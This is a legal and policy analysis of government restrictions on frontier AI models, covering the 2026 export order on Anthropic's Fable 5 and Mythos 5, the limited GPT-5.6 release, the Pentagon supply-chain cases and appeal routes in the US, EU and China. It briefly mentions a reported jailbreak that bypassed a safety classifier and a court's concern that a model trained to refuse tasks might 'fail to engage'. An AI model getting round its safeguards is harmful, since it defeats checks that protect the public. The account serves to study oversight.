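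Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. At exactly 99%, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Commerce accepted the safeguard even though it sometimes fails.

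CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that about the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the jailbreak justified withdrawing the model.

The restoration came with conditions, none very precise. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed and to alter the approved list at any time. The letter of 30 June added that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, according to Expert Insights' *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*.

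Anthropic's own commitments are more specific. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards and provide staff to help test them. It will also notify the government quickly about serious jailbreaks, share its reports on malicious users before publishing them, and set aside computing power for government research. Some of this continues earlier work, and the company describes the rest as its own proposals.

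Both June letters restored access by removing the need for a licence, not by granting Anthropic one. Commerce could therefore bring the models back without saying what an applicant would have had to prove.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Unlike the order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government's request to OpenAI came before launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office asked the company to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before release. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) reports that the administration was to approve customers case by case.

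OpenAI complied on 26 June, and its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* said it was doing so at the government's request. The agencies hadn't yet published procedures or definitions for the voluntary framework, so OpenAI was following an unwritten process. CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. The public release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

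Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 8 July, described this as a green light. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. But about a week earlier, Lutnick had posted that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

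### A voluntary review backed by an export power

Four days after the order, Fortune editor Kahn argued in *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* that the United States now had a licensing regime it didn't want to admit to (Kahn, 2026). This was literally true for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because between 12 and 30 June Commerce read the law as requiring a licence before any foreign person could use them. It is less clear whether developers of other models also need permission.

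Under the executive order, a developer can ignore the review and release its model, and officials have no power to refuse. The White House can also point out that it sent a letter to only one company and that OpenAI agreed to a request.

Kessler's testimony weakens that defence. Asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, he said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the executive order. A developer that serves customers worldwide and can't check their nationality has to treat an export order as an order to shut down. If it expects such an order, it will wait for officials to finish, as it would for a licence.

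The strength of that pressure depends on how long a shutdown is likely to last. Suppose a new model would earn the same amount every day and a full review would delay its release by 30 days. Anthropic lost its models for about 18 days, so a developer certain to receive the same order would still lose less revenue by skipping the review. If the developer expected an order to last 60 days, the expected revenue loss would be the same with or without the review at a 50% chance of an order. But Lutnick's letter had no end date, and a shutdown might also drive away investors and customers. A developer might also need some of those 30 days for its own testing, which would reduce the revenue lost to the review.

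So for models at about Mythos's level, the arrangement is close to a licence. It protects a developer less than an ordinary licence, because nobody has published the criteria and taking part in a review doesn't prevent a later order. Anthropic had shown officials its model before launch, and an order still took it offline three days after launch. A developer in Anthropic's position can't count on the notice and chance to comply that federal licence holders normally get, and the executive order expressly creates no rights that the developer could enforce.

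The export power would also be a poor substitute for a licence aimed at catastrophic risk. It depends on foreign access, so a developer that could verify nationality could keep selling a dangerous model to Americans. The regulations exempt software that is already widely available, which would make it hard to control a model whose weights anyone can download. An accident inside a laboratory, like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face a month later, needn't involve an export.

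In June, shortly before Anthropic received the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to stop the deployment of a model that third-party assessment shows to be unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. The company was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had declared it a supply-chain risk after it sought limits on military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. These events don't prove the order was retaliation, since Amazon had reported a real bypass and Commerce lifted the controls within three weeks, but without published criteria or test results, outsiders have no good way to rule that out.

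## Challenging a decision: developers, customers and the public

A lawsuit can force officials to produce the evidence behind a decision. Anthropic resolved the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through talks with the Commerce Department, so no judge ruled on the government's evidence. But the company already had lawsuits against the Pentagon over a different order, and those cases show how American courts treat a claim that an AI model threatens national security.

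### Five questions

Anyone who wants to contest a decision about a model needs to know five things:

1. Who may challenge it?
2. Which court or other body hears the challenge?
3. Does the decision stay in force in the meantime?
4. How closely will that body examine the technical judgement?
5. What does the winner get?

The third can matter more than all the others combined, because a frontier model may be out of date within a year, but debates about appeal rights tend to focus on the first two.

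| Decision | Who may challenge | Before whom | In force meanwhile? | Review of technical findings | What a winner usually gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US agency refuses or revokes a licence | The company; others with a concrete injury | Federal court | Yes, unless the court pauses it | Deferential | A new decision by the agency |
| US export-control order | The company; possibly its customers | Commerce, or a federal court on narrow grounds | Yes, unless one of them pauses it | Very limited | An end to the order |
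| New York fine for not registering | The company | State court | Yes, unless the court pauses it | Whether substantial evidence supports the finding | Cancellation of the fine |
| European Commission restricts a model | The provider; rarely anyone else | EU General Court | Yes, unless the court pauses it | Deferential on complex judgements, strict on facts | Annulment |
| European Chemicals Agency demands more data | The company; rarely anyone else | Board of Appeal, then the General Court | No | Close, by technical and legal experts | Annulment or a replacement decision |
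| Chinese authority cancels a filing | The company | A reconsideration authority or a court | Usually | Mainly legality | Annulment or a new decision |

### How American judges review a technical judgement

The Administrative Procedure Act requires federal courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from one of the Pentagon cases, quotes the usual test. An agency fails it by relying on factors Congress didn't intend it to consider, ignoring an important part of the problem, contradicting its own evidence, or reaching a conclusion too implausible to be a matter of expert disagreement.

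Suppose a federal agency refuses a licence because a developer's filter let through seven of 3,000 dangerous requests, when the developer had claimed a rate below one in 1,000. The developer replies that all seven were rewordings of one question and should count as one failure. A judge wouldn't decide who was right about the statistics, but would probably set the refusal aside if the agency had ignored the reply. If the agency had answered that real attackers also reword their questions, the refusal would probably stand.

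Judges defer most when an agency makes a scientific prediction. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule that required licensing boards to assume that buried waste would release no radiation into the environment, although the NRC had admitted that this was uncertain. The Court held that judges should generally be "at their most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science". Forecasts of what a frontier model might do would fit that description well.

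Judges defer less to agencies on what a statute means. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old rule that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now find the best reading themselves, though Congress can still expressly leave some choices to an agency. If the FRONTIER Act became law, a court would decide for itself whether the harm in an "imminent catastrophic risk" must be expected soon. The court would defer far more to the Commerce Secretary on whether a particular model posed such a risk.

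A developer that wins in court doesn't necessarily get its licence. The court normally sends the case back to the agency, which can refuse again for better reasons. The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't provide compensation for lost revenue, so a developer could lose billions of dollars even if it wins completely.

### Export controls

Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of this. 50 U.S.C. 4821 exempts the Commerce Department's actions under the Export Control Reform Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review and from its section 558, which gives licence holders notice and a chance to comply.

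A company can still bring constitutional claims, or argue that Commerce acted entirely outside its powers. The second argument rarely succeeds, and in 2025 the Supreme Court compared it to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against a Chinese company that Commerce had put on a list of restricted firms. The court said the company had to show a clear and extreme error, not just a misreading of the statute.

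The exemption favors Commerce in the dispute over whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export. Under the ordinary rules, Anthropic could have won by persuading a judge that the narrow reading of "export" was better. Under section 4821, it would probably have had to show that Commerce's reading was plainly wrong.

The company could also have appealed to Commerce's Under Secretary for Industry and Security within 45 days (15 CFR 756.2). The order stays in force during an appeal unless the Under Secretary agrees to pause it, and the Under Secretary also runs the bureau that made the decision.

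### Pausing an order

A federal judge who is asked to pause an order considers whether the challenger is likely to win, whether waiting would do it irreparable harm, and how a pause would affect the other side and the public. In 1986, Judge Richard Posner expressed most of this as a formula. A court should grant the pause if

P × D > (1 − P) × G

where P is the challenger's chance of winning, D is the harm it suffers if the court wrongly leaves the order in force, and G is the harm to others if the court wrongly pauses it.

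If the 45-day order costs a developer $6.2 billion in revenue and the developer has a 60% chance of winning, the left side is $3.7 billion. If pausing the order would create a 1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, G is $10 billion and the right side is $4 billion, so the court should refuse the pause, even though the developer is probably right. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.5%, the right side falls to $2 billion and the court should grant the pause. The answer depends on a small probability that nobody can measure to within a factor of two. Few judges do this arithmetic, and many would accept the government's account of the danger.

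The two Pentagon cases began on the same day, 9 March 2026. The judge in California blocked the government's measures on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to pause a related order. That court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. The court accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm and expedited the case.

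Even on that schedule, the ruling came 200 days after Anthropic filed. The June order on Fable 5 lasted about 18 days. A developer that sued over a similar order might get it paused before the order ended, but would almost certainly not get a judgment by then.

### The Pentagon cases

Anthropic had refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, which excluded it from defence contracts. He acted under two statutes, and challenges under each go to a different court. These cases concern government purchasing, and a government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. But the judges had to review an official's prediction that a developer's technology endangers national security, and an order to halt a model would rest on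 the same kind of claim.

Anthropic won in California on 27 August. The statute in that case, 10 U.S.C. 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Rita Lin held that the statute was aimed at covert acts, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The government argued that courts must be most deferential to its predictions about supply-chain risk, much as in *Baltimore Gas*. Lin replied that even with maximum deference, nothing in the record gave reason to suspect sabotage.

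The record was a four-page memorandum, which an official wrote one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. The official's main concern was that Anthropic could switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. But undisputed evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California showed that Anthropic can't reach a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model first. The government then dropped that claim and argued that a future version might contain hidden flaws. The day after the designation became final, the memorandum's author had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

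The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the government on 25 September. The case concerned 41 U.S.C. 4713, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented and would have limited "manipulate" to deceptive or subversive acts, to match the surrounding words.

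The difference in wording explains much of the split, and the majority accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive. It doesn't explain all of it:

| Issue | California court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Milder measures | The Pentagon had to consider them seriously, and the record showed no sign that it did | The Secretary could choose a "clean break" over a slow review of each system |
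| Notice | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first, because nothing was urgent | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Retaliation | The government punished Anthropic for its speech | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

Lin thought that following the proper procedure might have changed Hegseth's mind. The D.C. Circuit majority thought it wouldn't have, according to Anthropic's request for a rehearing, which The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises.

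Lin's decision shows that a judge without technical training can check some claims about AI well. Whether a company can switch off an installed model is a question of fact that an engineer's sworn explanation can settle. Neither court tried to estimate how likely Claude was to fail in a military operation. A developer fighting an order to halt its model is therefore likely to do better by challenging the government's facts and its reading of the statute than by arguing that the danger is small.

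On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same panel or the full court. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

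### State proceedings against DIGIT

A company that wanted to challenge DIGIT, the office that runs New York's register, would use Article 78 of the state's Civil Practice Law and Rules. It would normally have four months from the final decision to file. If DIGIT had fined it for not registering, the court would ask whether substantial evidence supported DIGIT's findings, for example that the company's revenue had passed $500 million. The court would decide for itself what the Act means, including the undefined term "large frontier model" in the clause on daily fines.

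Article 78 also lets a court order an official to perform a duty that involves no discretion. This would be the natural remedy if DIGIT refused to accept a company's complete disclosure statement, since the office has no power to refuse one on the merits.

The daily fine would reach only about $120,000 in four months, so a company would probably sue mainly to find out whether the Act covered it. The Attorney General can collect the larger penalties only by going to court and proving the violation first, which protects the developer better than a right to appeal afterwards.

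### Is a model speech?

American developers have a constitutional argument against licensing itself. If a model is speech, a law that requires permission to publish it is a prior restraint. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel accepted this argument for a mathematician who needed an export licence to publish the source code of an encryption program. The panel objected that officials had too much discretion and that applicants had too little protection against delay. But the court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before they did.

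Export cases often end without a ruling on the agency's powers. The D.C. Circuit (2007) dismissed an appeal over arms exports as moot and vacated the lower court's opinion, because the State Department was unlikely to repeat the actions at issue. The Second Circuit (2020) declined to decide whether arms-export licensing violated a company's right to free speech, because the company's plans didn't need a licence. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), before the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, the government similarly argued against a ruling on files for 3D-printed guns because the State Department no longer controlled their export. An agency can therefore avoid a ruling on its powers by giving way in the one case before the court.

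The usual reply to the speech argument is that the government may regulate what code does. In 2001 another appeals court held that software for unlocking DVDs was speech, but it applied a less demanding test because the law targeted what the software did. Model weights should be easier to regulate than source code, because people don't read a model's billions of parameters to learn from them, as programmers do with source code.

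The reply is weaker when applied to a model's answers, because people do read those. A government could probably defend an order against a model that breaks into computer networks, but it would have much more trouble defending one against a model whose political answers it disliked.

A law that restrains speech can be constitutional if it has the right safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to act quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. Anthropic's draft bill would meet those conditions most easily, because a judge decides before the model is stopped. The FRONTIER Act would be more vulnerable to challenge, because a provisional order could last 45 days before a court examined the evidence.

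### The European Union

Before the European Commission restricts a model, it normally has to hear the provider. Its decision must give reasons and explain how the provider can appeal. The provider then has two months and ten days to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Article 93 of the AI Act calls these measures "requests", but EU courts look at a measure's legal effects when deciding whether it can be challenged. Since a provider that ignores a request can be fined, the request should be open to challenge.

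On complex technical questions the court looks for a "manifest error", which is roughly as deferential as American review. But it also checks whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, complete and capable of supporting the conclusion. The Court of Justice set out this standard in a 2005 merger case, *Commission v. Tetra Laval*. Suppose the Commission restricted a model because it broke into a simulated network in three of ten attempts, which the Commission treated as proof of a 30% success rate. The provider could point out that the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The Commission might still win by explaining why even 7% was too dangerous.

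A case about TikTok is the best guide to a dispute over the AI Act's systemic-risk class. The Digital Markets Act presumes from a company's size that it is a "gatekeeper", and lets the company argue that it is an exception. The AI Act does much the same for systemic risk, based on the computation used to train a model. In November 2023, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, sued over its designation as a gatekeeper. The court's president refused to suspend the decision in February 2024, because ByteDance hadn't shown that waiting would cause it serious and irreparable harm. ByteDance lost the case that July, after a fast-track procedure of eight months.

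Judges can review fines much more closely. Article 101 gives the Court of Justice "unlimited jurisdiction" over them, so it can lower or raise the Commission's figure. But fines may be where close review matters least. A company with revenue of $50 billion risks a fine of at most $1.5 billion, but would lose about four times as much if a restriction kept its whole business offline for 45 days.

### A specialist appeal board

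An appeal body for AI could be modelled on the one in the EU's chemicals law. A company can appeal to the European Chemicals Agency's Board of Appeal if the agency rejects its registration file as incomplete or demands further studies after an evaluation. The board normally has a chair, a technically qualified member and a legally qualified member, all independent of the officials who made the decision. A company has three months to appeal, and can take the board's decision to the General Court.

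The board can use any power the agency has, so it can replace a bad decision instead of only annulling it. In 2019 the General Court confirmed that the board isn't limited to looking for manifest errors. The board examines the company's scientific objections on their merits, but it doesn't repeat the whole evaluation.

An AI board like this could settle the argument about the seven failures, which a generalist judge would avoid deciding. Its members would need to understand both model testing and the dangers in question, and few such people work outside the developers. It might also be too slow, since chemicals appeals often last more than a year.

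An appeal to the chemicals board automatically suspends the decision, a rule that shouldn't carry over to AI unchanged. Suspension does little harm when the agency has asked for another animal study, but it would let a developer restart a model that officials had halted in an emergency. An AI law could suspend classifications and demands for documents during an appeal, but keep emergency orders in force and have the board rule on them within days.

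### China

A Chinese company can ask for administrative reconsideration within 60 days of learning of a decision, and can generally sue within six months. The provincial government would usually reconsider a provincial office's decision, and the Cyberspace Administration of China would reconsider its own. The decision normally stays in force during either process. Courts mainly review whether an official followed the law and had enough evidence, but they can also annul a decision that is "obviously inappropriate".

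A company whose application never gets an answer can complain that officials failed to perform a legal duty. Since 2024 it has had to seek reconsideration before going to court. It could argue that officials are bound by the 2022 rules on algorithms, which give them 30 working days to accept a complete filing. Officials could reply that a filing isn't complete until the model passes their tests.

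No developer is publicly known to have sued over a generative AI filing. A company that expects to file its next model with the same office has good reason not to sue.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

A customer may be more willing to sue than a developer that must keep working with its regulator. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Legion as a San Jose company that uses Anthropic's models to make drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, so the June order applied to them directly. Legion sued the government in Washington on 23 June, 11 days after Fable 5 went offline. It asked the judge to vacate the order and indicated it would also seek an injunction.

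MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws. According to Harvard Law Review, the complaint also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials". The president can't restrict such materials under the main sanctions statute, but Commerce hadn't relied on that statute, so the argument would mainly have stopped the government from using it as an alternative justification.

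Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" because a company that falls behind in AI can't recover the lost time. Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, told Business Standard that the government could do the same to another company, "like OpenAI". Three days after the suit, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Legion probably had the right to sue. It could point to a concrete injury that began with the order, and Anthropic would presumably have restored Legion's access if the order had been lifted. Section 4821 would have made it harder for Legion to win on the merits. A win might also have helped only Legion. Since 2025 the Supreme Court has generally limited injunctions to what the plaintiffs need, and a judge who couldn't use the Administrative Procedure Act might have had no power to vacate the order for everyone.

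Commerce lifted the last restrictions on 30 June. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had then voluntarily dropped its claims. Legion might have been able to continue, because Commerce had reserved the right to impose new licence requirements. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the government can't end a case by stopping the disputed conduct unless it shows that the conduct isn't likely to resume. But Legion had its model back and little reason to keep paying for the lawsuit. The case ended without a decision on whether a prompt from Canada is an export.

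### Complaints, alerts and hearings

People who want a regulator to be stricter have fewer rights to challenge its decisions than a company that wants it to be more lenient. A company that is unlawfully restricted is clearly harmed and has money for lawyers. If the regulator unlawfully fails to act, it may expose millions of people to a small risk each, but American courts usually require a more specific injury before they will hear a case.

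In the EU, a company that builds products on someone else's general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office under Article 89 of the AI Act. It must give reasons and identify the rule it thinks the model's developer has broken. Under Article 90, the scientific panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The panel's alert carries more weight because it comes from independent experts and can lead directly to an evaluation. Ordinary users can't use either procedure, and neither obliges the Commission to act. A complainant would also struggle to get a court to order an investigation.

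New York lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to DIGIT. A report could alert the office to an incident that a developer had missed or hidden. Filing a report doesn't make someone a party to any proceeding, and the Act creates no private right to sue over a violation.

Section 189 of the US Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to grant a hearing on a reactor licence to anyone whose interest the proceeding may affect. For a new reactor, the commission has generally presumed that people who live within about 50 miles qualify. Anyone requesting a hearing must also raise a specific objection, supported by facts or expert opinion. A board, usually a lawyer and two technical experts, then hears the dispute before the commission makes a final decision on the licence. A 2025 executive order told the commission to streamline its hearings, so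 these rules may become narrower.

People who don't take part in the hearing can lose their right to go to court. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court held that Texas and a landowner couldn't challenge a licence to store nuclear waste, because they hadn't become parties to the commission's proceeding. The landowner had tried to join, but the commission refused. The D.C. Circuit rejected a challenge to that refusal in 2023.

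An AI licensing law couldn't use the 50-mile rule to decide who may challenge a licence, because the people a model affects don't live around a single site. If anyone could take part, a hearing might never end. A legislature could instead limit hearings to groups with relevant knowledge, such as hospitals, network defenders and companies that build on the model, and require each to identify a specific flaw in the developer's safety case. It would also have to decide how much of the evidence these groups could see, because a detailed account of a filter's weaknesses would help attackers.

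### Challenges to the laws themselves

A developer may prefer to challenge the law itself rather than a decision made under it. The federal government may also challenge state laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over AI laws that conflict with his policy. He also told officials to look for ways to withhold some broadband funding from those states. The order can't invalidate a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade a court.

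The order suggests arguing that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. That argument would be hard to make against New York, because its law treats local and out-of-state developers alike. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

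Another argument is that federal law already overrides the state rules. But Congress hasn't enacted safety standards for frontier models, and the model reviews in Trump's June order are voluntary. A company can take part in the federal review and also file a statement in New York. The argument would be much stronger if Congress expressly displaced state rules, but the redraft of the FRONTIER Act would reportedly displace only the weaker ones.

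Free speech may be the most promising ground for a challenge, because these laws make companies publish information. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California law that required social media companies to report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. It also blocked a requirement to assess whether online services might expose children to harmful content. A developer could argue that a safety framework similarly forces it to give opinions on a disputed subject. The states could answer that the earlier laws concerned lawful speech, while a framework describes how a company tests and secures a product. This answer works better for a list of tests than for a company's view of how likely a catastrophe is. California is more exposed to this challenge than New York, because those rulings bind only the federal courts in the western states.

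Federal laws would face different objections. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a defendant accused of securities fraud was entitled to a jury when the government sought civil penalties. If officials imposed the FRONTIER Act's fines without going to court, a developer might demand a jury too. That argument wouldn't work against the New York fine, because the Seventh Amendment right to a jury in civil cases doesn't apply to the states.

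The deadline for asking the EU courts to annul the original AI Act directly passed in 2024. A provider that challenges a Commission decision can still argue that the rule it is based on is invalid. If the judges agreed, they would annul the decision and disregard the rule in that case. The rule would formally remain in the Act, but the Commission could hardly keep applying it to other developers.
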